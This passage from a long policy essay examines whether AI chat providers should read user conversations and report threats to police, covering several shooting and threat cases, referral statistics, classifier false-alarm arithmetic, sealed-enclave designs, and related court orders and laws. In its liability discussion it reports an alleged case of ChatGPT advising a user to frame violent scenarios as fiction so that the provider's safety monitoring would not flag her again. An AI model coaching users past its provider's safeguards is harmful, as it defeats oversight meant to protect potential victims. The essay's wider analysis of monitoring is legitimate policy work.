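OpenAI at first defended its threshold. It said that police arriving unannounced at someone's home can cause distress and that reporting too readily raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Within a week, it had told Canada's AI minister that it would now report the same account. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes the company's letter, which promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned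 users who come back. The suspect had opened a second account after the ban. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised publicly for not alerting the police.

The software flagged the account and people reviewed it, so detection worked, but the company set the bar for calling the police too high, as it has more or less conceded. It is less certain that a call would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the shooter from earlier mental health contacts, and Roblox had banned her for activity in a game about a shooting spree. A report from OpenAI might have led someone to connect these facts, or it might have led only to one visit, eight months before the attack, in which officers found nothing to act on.

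On a sealed service without alerts, OpenAI's employees would have had nothing to debate. After the shooting, the company also gave the Canadian police information about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. A service that keeps no chats would have had very little to give.

In the Strasbourg case, by contrast, OpenAI reported the user. On 3 April 2026, a 37-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to get a Glock pistol to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or France's domestic intelligence service. Flash.gr's *Παρακολουθεί η OpenAI τις συζητήσεις μας με το ChatGPT;*, a Greek account based on French newspapers, says that OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted Pharos, the French police platform for reports of illegal online content. A French tactical police unit arrested him within hours. The prosecutor dropped the case the next day because he had only asked a chatbot a question. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الشرطة الفرنسية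 توقف مستخدماً "جرّب" الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the police found no weapon at his home and that he was admitted to a psychiatric hospital against his will. He said he had been testing how closely AI companies watch their users.

A French police union praised the response, which was impressively fast, but an armed unit went to the home of a man who had no gun and had committed no offence serious enough to prosecute. OpenAI's reviewers could hardly have known that. A reviewer can tell a threat from a line in a novel but can't see whether the writer has a gun at home.

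A Florida woman told Anthropic's Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, a human review team read it, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home on 30 September, and she faces a felony charge of making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The court appointed a public defender and set the arraignment for 2 November, according to Arab 48's *محادثة مع "كلود" تنتهي باعتقال امرأة في فلوريدا* (2026). She told investigators that she used the chatbot as a diary. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* reports that she denied any real intention to attack, and a court has not yet decided whether she is guilty.

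The charge may depend on the chat being readable. Tom's Hardware points out that the Florida statute covers threats sent in any way that lets another person view them, and Anthropic's reviewers could view this one. If no human could have read the message, a defence lawyer might argue that she had not threatened anyone.

Other referrals have had different outcomes. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI for messages about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. His case is probably the closest to that of the man with the plan for Friday. A user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and threatened Anthropic's chief executive, but the police didn't arrest him. In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days over chats in which he allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son. He denies guilt. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement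 referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports his lawyer's complaint that OpenAI handed over what he had typed but not ChatGPT's answers.

### What the published counts cover

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals for July to September 2026 is the best public number on how often AI providers report users to the authorities, but it isn't very informative. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison and didn't say which countries were involved or how many cases led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including those details.

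The companies' older transparency reports mostly count requests they received from governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures for July to December 2025.

| Type of request | OpenAI received | OpenAI disclosed data | Anthropic received | Anthropic disclosed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 224 | 146 | 20 | 7 |
| Content of chats | 75 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

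Requests to OpenAI from the authorities rose sharply in the first half of 2026, to 620 for account details, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These figures exclude cases in which the company approached the police itself. Anthropic's figure of zero emergency requests likewise doesn't show how many users it reported, and the company doesn't appear to publish that number.

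Reports of child abuse material are far more common. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 15,079 for the same period, of which 12,614 came from matching files against hashes of known images. Software in a TEE could also do this matching, but nobody could report a match unless the software was allowed to send the result out of the TEE.

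Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months, for all kinds of violations. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and the company reversed 42,000, or roughly one appeal in nine. Police reports presumably get much more care, so this figure isn't their error rate. However, a company can't undo a police raid that follows a mistaken report the way it can undo a mistaken ban.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

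In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. A classifier catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

1,200 × 0.99 ≈ 1,190 true alerts

1,199,998,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000 false alerts

Only about one alert in a thousand is correct, although the classifier sounds excellent. If the company sent every alert to the police without reviewing it, officers would visit about a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one. The harmless people would include crime novelists, angry teenagers and perhaps the man's former business partner, who had asked the chatbot what to do about a threat against him.

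This is why somebody has to read the chats before anyone calls the police. At five minutes a chat, reviewing 1.2 million alerts a week would take 100,000 hours, or the full-time work of 2,500 people. The reviewers would also have to be very accurate. If they passed on one false alarm in a hundred, the police would still receive 12,000 wrong reports a week, compared with fewer than 1,200 correct ones. OpenAI actually makes about 15 referrals a week, so it evidently discards nearly everything before that stage, though outsiders can't see how many real threats it discards too.

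A second classifier could take over some of the reading. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 1,200 false alerts would remain, along with 1,180 true ones. But the mistakes would probably be related. If one classifier wrongly flags a murder scene from a novel, another may well flag it too, whereas a person who reads the earlier messages will see that it is fiction.

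Better classifiers reduce the reviewers' workload. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that a new tool for detecting child abuse images flagged 48% fewer pictures in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones. But in the invented example, halving the false alarms would still leave 600,000 a week.

### Advice inside the chat

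Even if no employee can read the man's chat, the model can still urge him to get help. OpenAI says ChatGPT already points people in distress to local crisis services and encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust.

In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If this happens several times, the company may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A sealed service could end chats this way too, but pausing the account would be harder if the service kept no records.

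A user who may endanger someone else can ignore this advice. Advice is better suited to someone at risk of suicide, because the person reading it is also the person in danger.

Some people change their minds, and a man who knows that nobody will report him may be more willing to say what he is planning and listen to the AI's advice. This argument deserves more weight than it usually gets in debates about monitoring, because people who fear the police may otherwise tell no one. But it needs evidence of how often such advice works, and neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published any on threats against other people.

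### An alert without the text

A sealed service could also send the provider an alert for "violence, severe" that identifies the account. The provider could then pause the account, which might frustrate the man but wouldn't protect his former partner.

A provider that cannot read a user's conversations could hardly report that user to the police. An officer would ask what the user had written and whom they had threatened, and the provider wouldn't know. The emergency exception in US law requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger, and a company would struggle to claim that belief based on a filter whose flags are wrong 999 times in a thousand.

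Supporters of such alerts could reply that the police may have the missing information. In Tumbler Ridge, an officer who knew the suspect's history might have seen why an alert mattered. But to make that connection, the police would have to receive the alerts about everyone else too, giving them a list of 1.2 million mostly harmless people each week.

The provider could make the alert more specific, for example "named victim, attack planned within a week". That would be much more useful to an investigator, but each added detail would disclose more of what the user wrote, including when the user is one of the hundreds of people writing thrillers that fit the description.

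Another possibility is to alert someone who knows him. OpenAI's parental controls work roughly like this. Parents can't open a teenager's chats but may receive a warning about signs of acute distress. In April, the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who can be notified if the adult may need support. A brother who got such a message could ring the man that evening.

This works only if the man has named his brother, and someone planning an assault may prefer to name nobody. Human reviewers also check the existing parental warnings before they go out, but on a sealed service false alarms would go straight to the family. A mother who receives three in a month will probably stop opening them.

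### A report from the user

The man has no reason to report himself, and unlike a business customer, he has no staff to do it for him. Opening a chat voluntarily is more useful to someone under false suspicion, such as a novelist who could show the detective the rest of the chapter. In the Brazilian case, the defence could use a verifiable copy of the whole chat to supply the answers that OpenAI allegedly left out. VCT, the system of linked and signed fingerprints from the last section, could show that nobody had edited the copy.

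Privacy advocates might object that police would soon expect everyone to open their chats and would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. That risk already exists with phones. Courts can limit what investigators may infer from a refusal, but they have much less control over what an officer thinks when someone refuses.

### Opening a chat automatically

The remaining option is for the sealed software to unseal certain chats automatically so that a person can read them. The TEE would score each chat as usual. If the score passed a threshold, it would encrypt the flagged messages with a key belonging to the provider's reviewers and send them out. Every other chat would stay sealed. Remote attestation would cover this rule like the rest of the code, so the provider couldn't easily change it in secret. Apple's abandoned photo scanner also had a threshold. No large AI provider appears to offer automatic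 unsealing for chats.

Reporting users to the authorities would help the former business partner more than any of the other options. Reviewers could read the man's message within hours, judge it in context and call the police before Friday. But they would need to know his identity, which Incognito Chat is designed to hide from Meta's servers. His phone would therefore have to send it sealed, and the TEE would release it only along with an opened chat.

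The false alarms are now a privacy problem as well as a workload. With the hypothetical classifier, strangers would read 1.2 million private chats a week. If its errors were spread randomly across users, about one user in twenty would have a chat read within a year. In practice, the errors would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as nurses and crime writers.

The provider could choose a stricter threshold. Suppose it wrongly flags one user in 100,000 and catches 60% of the people planning violence. Reviewers would then open about 12,700 chats a week, of which 720 would be real threats, and about 27 full-time staff could read them all. But the provider would miss 480 dangerous people instead of 12. Whether the stricter threshold is acceptable depends on which service it is compared with. Users would have much more privacy than on an ordinary service, where the provider can read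 far more chats, but much less than on Incognito Chat, where Meta opens no chat unless the user reports it.

A more serious objection, which critics also raised against Apple's plan, is that a government could force the provider to widen the search. The provider could write a weekly limit into the code on how many chats can be exposed, say 15,000, so that even a corrupted classifier couldn't expose everyone. This would protect well against mass surveillance but do almost nothing to protect one journalist, because her chats would take up only a few places under the limit. Pranksters could also use up the limit with fake threats, and the man's message might then have to wait until the limit resets.

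The service would also have to decide when to tell people that someone has read their chat. If it told the man at once, he might act sooner or destroy evidence. If it never told anyone, users couldn't find out how often the software was wrong. It could follow Anthropic's practice with government requests, which is to notify the affected user unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. A sealed service could have the phone automatically display a notice after, say, 90 days, which the provider couldn't secretly cancel.

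Some dangerous users would leave for a model on their own computer, but recent cases suggest that others would stay. The Florida woman confided in a service whose privacy policy allowed disclosure to the police. The headline of Constantin (2026), *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, comes from a warning that many users seem not to have absorbed. Automatic unsealing would mostly catch people like the Florida woman, who are careless, distressed or not thinking about who might read their conversations. Some of these people are dangerous, but the group also includes people who only wanted a diary.

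## What the law asks of a provider that cannot read

A provider that never sees a threat can't report it, but the provider may also be harder to sue over that threat. No general law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to require AI providers to be able to read their users' chats. Most of the pressure to keep chats readable comes from lawsuits, court orders for evidence, and a few bills written on the assumption that providers can read them.

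### How far ignorance protects a provider

Suppose the man carries out his plan on Friday, and his former business partner survives and sues the company behind the chatbot. The partner's lawyers could demand the chat, the filter's scores and any reviewer's notes from an ordinary service, but they would find almost nothing on a sealed one. Christakis and Swire call this "no knowledge, no liability". Recent American suits against chatbot companies depend heavily on what the company knew or should have known, and a company doesn't know the contents of a chat it can't read.

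The slogan overstates their argument. They expect liability to fall substantially, but accept that plaintiffs could still argue that the provider *should* have known enough to act. Courts would then probably look mainly at how the provider designed the model and its filters.

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting contain both kinds of claim. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) counts 41 lawsuits, brought in California by victims' families, survivors, the British Columbia government and the local school district. The plaintiffs say two of the employees who reviewed the shooter's account thought she posed a credible threat. The September complaints also allege that the company's leaders vetoed a recommendation to refer the chats to the police, according to *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times,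 2026). OpenAI disputes parts of this account, including who took part in the decision.

This claim is strong because OpenAI monitored the account. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province describes the chat logs and the company's internal review records as the most important evidence.

Other claims don't depend on anyone at OpenAI having read the conversations. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province also accuses the company of designing an unsafe product. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a magazine report that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction so that OpenAI's systems would not flag her again. If that is true, the fault is in the model and would have existed even if OpenAI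 couldn't read the chat.

In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with AI as it does books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A ruling on 3 December dealt with public access to the chat logs and left these arguments undecided.

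Even if the court accepts the comparison with therapists, a court considering a sealed service would still have to decide whether a filter's flag counts as the company's knowledge when nobody at the company can see it. A therapist hears the threat in person, whereas only software processes it in a TEE.

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, is already using automatic flags as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Orlins reports in *Objection* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The family argues that the system detected the danger and the chats continued anyway.

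Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI blames the teenager's death on his misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Orlins adds that the company points to more than 100 occasions when ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources. The chat records therefore help both sides. A provider that kept no chats wouldn't face evidence like the 377 flags, but it also couldn't prove that its model had directed a user to help.

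No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in the Raine case or the Tumbler Ridge suits. The related *Garcia* case against Character Technologies settled in January 2026. In April, a federal judge let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and himself, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the dispute was over whether his estate could sue separately from his mother's.

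Newer complaints rely less on what the company knew. The parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died after reducing her medication, cite OpenAI's published rules for its models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that these rules firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text but give less weight to the guidance on medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for medical advice too. A Lebanese family's complaint, described in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), accuses the company of failing to intervene although it was technically able to flag dangerous chats.

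Both theories could work against a sealed service, because its provider still writes the model's rules and a filter inside a TEE can still flag a chat. But unless the user had saved the chat, nobody could show what the model had told the user. The plaintiffs' lawyers would have to enter similar prompts into the same version of the model and try to get similar answers.

American courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Meta presumably believes that some users of its chatbot are planning violence, but it has no such belief about any particular user, and it can give privacy as its reason for sealing everyone's chats. A claim of deliberate ignorance would be stronger against a company that switched off its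 alerts after its reviewers kept finding threats.

### Why lawsuits could discourage monitoring

A provider that monitors more rigorously gives future plaintiffs and prosecutors more evidence, which Christakis and Swire describe as a perverse incentive. Suppose two companies each host a chat with a future killer. One pays reviewers to read flagged chats, and a tired reviewer dismisses the warning. The other never looks at its chats. The victims' lawyers can show a jury the first company's mistake, including the reviewer's name and the time of the decision, but they may struggle to get past a motion to dismiss in a suit against the second.

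Online services had the same problem in the 1990s. In 1991, a federal court in New York dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe, which hadn't reviewed the content. Four years later, a New York state court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which largely protects services from claims over what their users post and lets them remove material in good faith. Section 230 probably doesn't cover a chatbot's answers, because the company's own model generates them.

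Reading chats can also expose a provider to lawsuits. The law firm Baker Botts counts 30 American cases in 2025 that accused businesses of wiretapping through chatbots, up from two in 2021. Most claims of this kind would be hard to bring against a company that can't read the chats.

So far, though, there is little sign that the lawsuits have made the big providers monitor less. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI lowered its threshold for calling the police. Bad publicity and angry governments encourage monitoring, while the liability rules discourage it. The legal incentive to monitor less may matter more to a smaller company that is designing a new service and has no reviewers yet.

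### What a warrant can reach

If a provider stores readable chats, the authorities can obtain them. According to Legal Tech Monitor (2026), a search warrant can force an AI company to produce a user's conversations, and the user can't stop it. EFF argues that the Constitution requires the police to get a warrant, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they ask a chatbot.

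It is less clear whether the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when providers may hand over messages, applies to chatbots. Stanford CIS (2026), a law school research centre, published an argument that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have readily treated what people send to a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer receives it, and a prompt to a chatbot travels the same way.

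OpenAI relied partly on the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats secret. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had not shown the Act applied to ChatGPT. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, including of instructions for making weapons. Global News gives 8 December as the date for unsealing the rest.

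Her ruling leaves open the possibility that the Act covers some chatbots, since OpenAI merely failed to prove its case. But if other judges go further and hold that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, users will lose important protections. The Act generally stops people in a civil dispute from getting messages directly from the provider, and it limits what a provider may volunteer to the police. Without it, users would depend much more on the company's own privacy policy.

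Stored chats also let police start a search without a suspect. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes the "reverse-prompt warrant", which police use to get a provider to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt. If the police found the intruder's tools on a victim's server, they might ask who had requested that code. A provider with 30 days of logs could search them, but Meta couldn't do this for Incognito Chat, even with a valid warrant.

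### Two kinds of order in the *New York Times* case

In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other news organisations brought against OpenAI, one order required the company to stop deleting chats, and others required it to give chats to the plaintiffs.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the newspapers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, and asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI therefore had to keep output that users expected it to delete, although it had not changed its own policy.

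The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended that duty as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the saved data no longer includes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

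The separate demand for 20 million chats covered an anonymised sample from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Wang rejected this, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang added another 88 million logs in March.

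| Order | What OpenAI had to do | Which chats |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation, May to September 2025 | Keep them | Those it would otherwise have deleted |
| Production, upheld January 2026 | Give them to the plaintiffs | An anonymised sample of 20 million |
| Further production, March 2026 | Give them to the plaintiffs | 88 million more logs |

Almost everyone in that sample had nothing to do with the dispute. Removing names helps them, but it can't fully protect someone who typed their own address or described a rare illness. A court can suspend a promise of deletion in a case the user has never heard of, which is probably the best argument against a privacy-minded user relying on one.

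### Content that only the customer, or nobody, can open

The preservation order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to keep. But a court can sometimes order a company to start saving data that it normally discards. In 2007, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file sharing, to preserve information about its users' requests that its servers had held only briefly in memory. A zero-retention provider handles plaintext on its ordinary servers, so a judge could try to order it to save that text.

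With a TEE, the provider can't read the memory. To save the man's chat, Meta would have to write new software, and phones would not connect to it until Meta had entered it in Cloudflare's public log. Even then, the order could cover only future chats. It isn't settled whether an American court could demand this. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

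When a business customer holds the records or the key, investigators will usually go to the customer. The employer in the stolen login case could produce the intruder's sessions from its own cloud storage, and it would risk penalties for destroying evidence if it withdrew the key to avoid doing so. Investigators might still prefer to ask the provider, to avoid warning the customer. While the key is active, the provider's software can open the records, and a court might order the company to use that access. Holding the key therefore gives the customer only limited protection against a secret order.

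### *United States v. Heppner*

Making conversations unreadable to the provider also doesn't protect copies the user keeps. Blockworks' *Your chatbot keeps receipts* recounts how Bradley Heppner, a finance executive whom prosecutors accused of looting $150 million from a company, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare his defence. Investigators found the resulting documents when they searched his home, so they didn't need to ask Anthropic for them.

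Heppner argued that the chats were privileged. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that they were not privileged, confidential or protected as trial preparation, according to Robo Rhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence* (2026). A magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion about a civil litigant's use of AI. Christakis considers it unsettled whether AI chats are protected as trial preparation.

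Rakoff reasoned in part that Anthropic's privacy policy let the company keep and disclose what Heppner typed, so Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality. A defendant who used a sealed service would have a better answer to that point. The result might still be the same, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it.

### Key escrow and the British order to Apple

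A government could get around most of these limits by requiring key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of each decryption key, or the means to recover it, and releases it when the police present a valid order. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed this for telephones with the Clipper chip. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key. A year later, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that callers could defeat the escrow while still using the encryption.

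Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists set out the broader objections in a 2015 report, *Keys Under Doormats*. A store of spare keys is a valuable target because whoever breaks into it can read everyone's messages. An extra entrance also makes a system more complicated, and so more likely to contain mistakes. Finally, modern services use short-lived keys and throw them away so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last month's messages, but escrow requires somebody to keep those keys.

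This last objection applies especially strongly to Incognito Chat, which stores neither keys nor chats. A spare key would be useless unless Meta also archived the conversations its users most wanted to keep private.

Banks and cloud companies already guard important keys, and splitting a key between institutions makes theft harder, as supporters of escrow can point out. But a bank can keep its most sensitive keys locked away and use them rarely, while thousands of police forces would need prompt access to an escrow system. Existing wiretap systems also give reason for concern. In late 2024, American officials said hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance requests.

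The United Kingdom's dispute with Apple shows how a government can demand access to encrypted data without using the word "escrow". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In early 2025, the press reported that the Home Office had served Apple with such an order concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most iCloud data, including backups, with keys only the user holds. In February, Apple withdrew the feature in the United Kingdom rather than build a way in, and it challenged the order before a tribunal.

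In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, news organisations were reporting a second order, limited to British users. The law forbids a company from revealing that it has received an order, so the public depends on leaks and on what the tribunal decides to publish.

A similar order to the operator of a sealed AI service would be harder to hide, because the new version would appear in the public log even if the company couldn't explain it. Researchers would know that something had changed, though they might not work out what the new version did. The company could also follow Apple and withdraw the feature, which would leave British users with the ordinary, readable chatbot.

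### Whether any law requires readable chats

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the most capable models directly. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. The Act doesn't require providers to read users' chats, and the voluntary code of practice for these models mentions privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor them after release. A provider that can't read chats could comply, but it would learn of fewer incidents, mostly from victims or journalists.

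The European Commission's 2022 draft regulation on child sexual abuse material went much further. It would have let authorities order messaging services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, and in November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. Parliament and the governments then had to negotiate a common text. The messaging rules concern communication between persons, so they probably would not cover a private chat with a bot.

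Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. When Parliament passed the law, ministers said Ofcom could use this power only once suitable technology existed. The Act was written for services where users encounter each other's content, so it fits private conversations with a chatbot poorly. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. A filter in a TEE could satisfy a duty to block such content, but Ofcom would need some proof that the filter worked.

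CALEA, a 1994 US federal law, requires telephone companies to make wiretaps possible. It exempts "information services", and it doesn't require a carrier to decrypt a call unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. Newer federal proposals focus on children. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would require age checks and keep AI companions away from minors.

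The states have moved faster. DLA Piper's *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026) counted at least nine state laws on chatbots and mental health by May, many with rules for responding to suicidal users. California already requires companion chatbots to refer such users to a crisis service, which software in a TEE can do. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. Meta tries to stop even the filters' results from leaving its TEEs, so if the law covers its chatbot, it would have to let a count of referrals out.

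A California bill, AB 1988, would create a much more direct conflict. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes the April 2026 version, which would require operators of companion chatbots to monitor conversations for credible signs that users intend to harm themselves *or others*. After the first sign, the chatbot would warn the user and offer a crisis line. After a second sign within 72 hours, it would stop answering until a human moderator had read the messages in context, decided what to do and recorded why. The moderator could then alert the authorities.

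The man's message about Friday would probably qualify if the chatbot counts as a companion under the law, and the committee notes that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT can. Incognito Chat could give the first warning, but it doesn't retain conversations, so it couldn't identify a message sent two days later in a new chat as the second. No moderator could read the messages either. Meta would have to open flagged chats automatically, keep some record between sessions, or withdraw the mode in California.

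| Law or proposal | Main demand | Could a sealed service comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Manage serious risks and report incidents | Probably, with less information |
| EU scanning proposal, governments' version of November 2025 | No compulsory scanning | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 121 | Scan for child abuse material if Ofcom orders it | Perhaps, if matches can leave the TEE |
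| California's companion chatbot law | Crisis referrals and a yearly count | Yes, if the count can leave the TEE |
| California's AB 1988, April 2026 version | Human review after a second warning sign | Not without opening the chat |

### When the provider's model writes half of the conversation

Police forces have warned since the 1990s that encryption is making them "go dark", meaning they have the legal right to read messages but no longer the ability. Christakis and Swire ask whether chatbots whose providers cannot read the conversations start a new dispute or continue the old one.

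Christakis and Swire see two differences between the cases. The state would be asking a chatbot company to remain able to read exchanges with its own product, and the company can't inspect what that product writes. But as in the other case, the company has chosen to encrypt, users have chosen the encrypted service, and readable alternatives are still on sale. Christakis and Swire think the deciding question in both cases is whether the benefit to investigators justifies the harm to the great majority of users, whom investigators have no reason to watch.

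The difference between messaging a model and messaging a person matters more for liability than for access. A court can reasonably hold a company responsible for what its model says, but not for what one stranger writes to another. A legislature can also set standards for the model and its filters without touching anyone's private messages. However, a store of spare decryption keys is just as dangerous when one party is a machine, because a thief who steals the keys can still read the conversation.

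Swire and his co-authors have also argued that the police are not really in the dark, because they now have location records, metadata, cloud backups and much else that earlier generations lacked. This argument works well for the intruder with the stolen login, because the attacked firm has its own server logs and the employer knows when the login was in use. It also works for solving a crime after the event. It is much weaker for the man with the plan for Friday, because he may have left no trace of it beforehand except in the chat.

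## Whether AI services should be unreadable to their providers

The law leaves AI companies mostly free to decide whether they can read their users' chats, so the decision is also a moral one. The answer may differ between the two invented cases. The intruder with the stolen login uses the model as a tool that the provider supplies. A provider that checks for this is watching its own sales, like a hardware shop that asks about a large order of lock picks. The man with the plan for Friday may not need the model's help and has only told it something. A provider that reads chats to find people like him is more like a stationer that reads its customers' diaries in case one contains a threat, even if it occasionally finds one.

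### The case for readable chats

The case for keeping chats readable needs four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Some misuse is grave enough to justify looking for it.
2. Monitoring prevents a meaningful part of that misuse.
3. No less intrusive measure does as well.
4. The harm prevented outweighs the privacy lost.

Recent evidence on hacking makes it hard to deny that some misuse is grave enough to count against making AI services unreadable to their providers. Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, interviewed Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to its Mythos model, which found many security flaws that people had missed in decades of reading Firefox's code. Krikorian concluded that finding bugs has become free. Mozilla used the results to protect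 its users, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws.

The damage so far is smaller than that suggests. In *AI #191*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, thezvi described one day in October 2026 as probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity, mainly because a leak exposed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, a day before the fix was available. The episode shows how much trouble a single flaw can cause, whether or not AI was involved. In the next issue, *AI #192*, thezvi wrote that testers and well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important hacks, so they hadn't done major damage, and warned that this luck would run out. No catastrophe has yet confirmed the premise, so it rests on what the models can do and on some serious but limited attacks, such as the one on roughly fifty organisations that Anthropic reported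 in September.

It is harder to show that monitoring prevents much of this. Anthropic has caught attackers by comparing their requests over time, and each ban at least interrupted an attacker's work. But a banned attacker can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, and nobody knows how many attackers the providers miss. Monitoring, quick patching by defenders, or luck could explain the lack of major damage in October. The premise is probably true for hacking, but the public evidence on planned violence is a handful of cases with very different outcomes, including one in which the provider detected the danger and told nobody.

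### Less intrusive measures

A provider could check who its customers are instead of reading what they write. Anthropic already verifies security professionals who want help with riskier tasks, and in October thezvi noted in *AI #189* that it had expanded the programme. An identity check doesn't have to reveal much. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* explains how a user could prove one fact from a document, such as the age on a driving licence, without disclosing the rest. A security tester might likewise prove that she has a qualification without giving her name.

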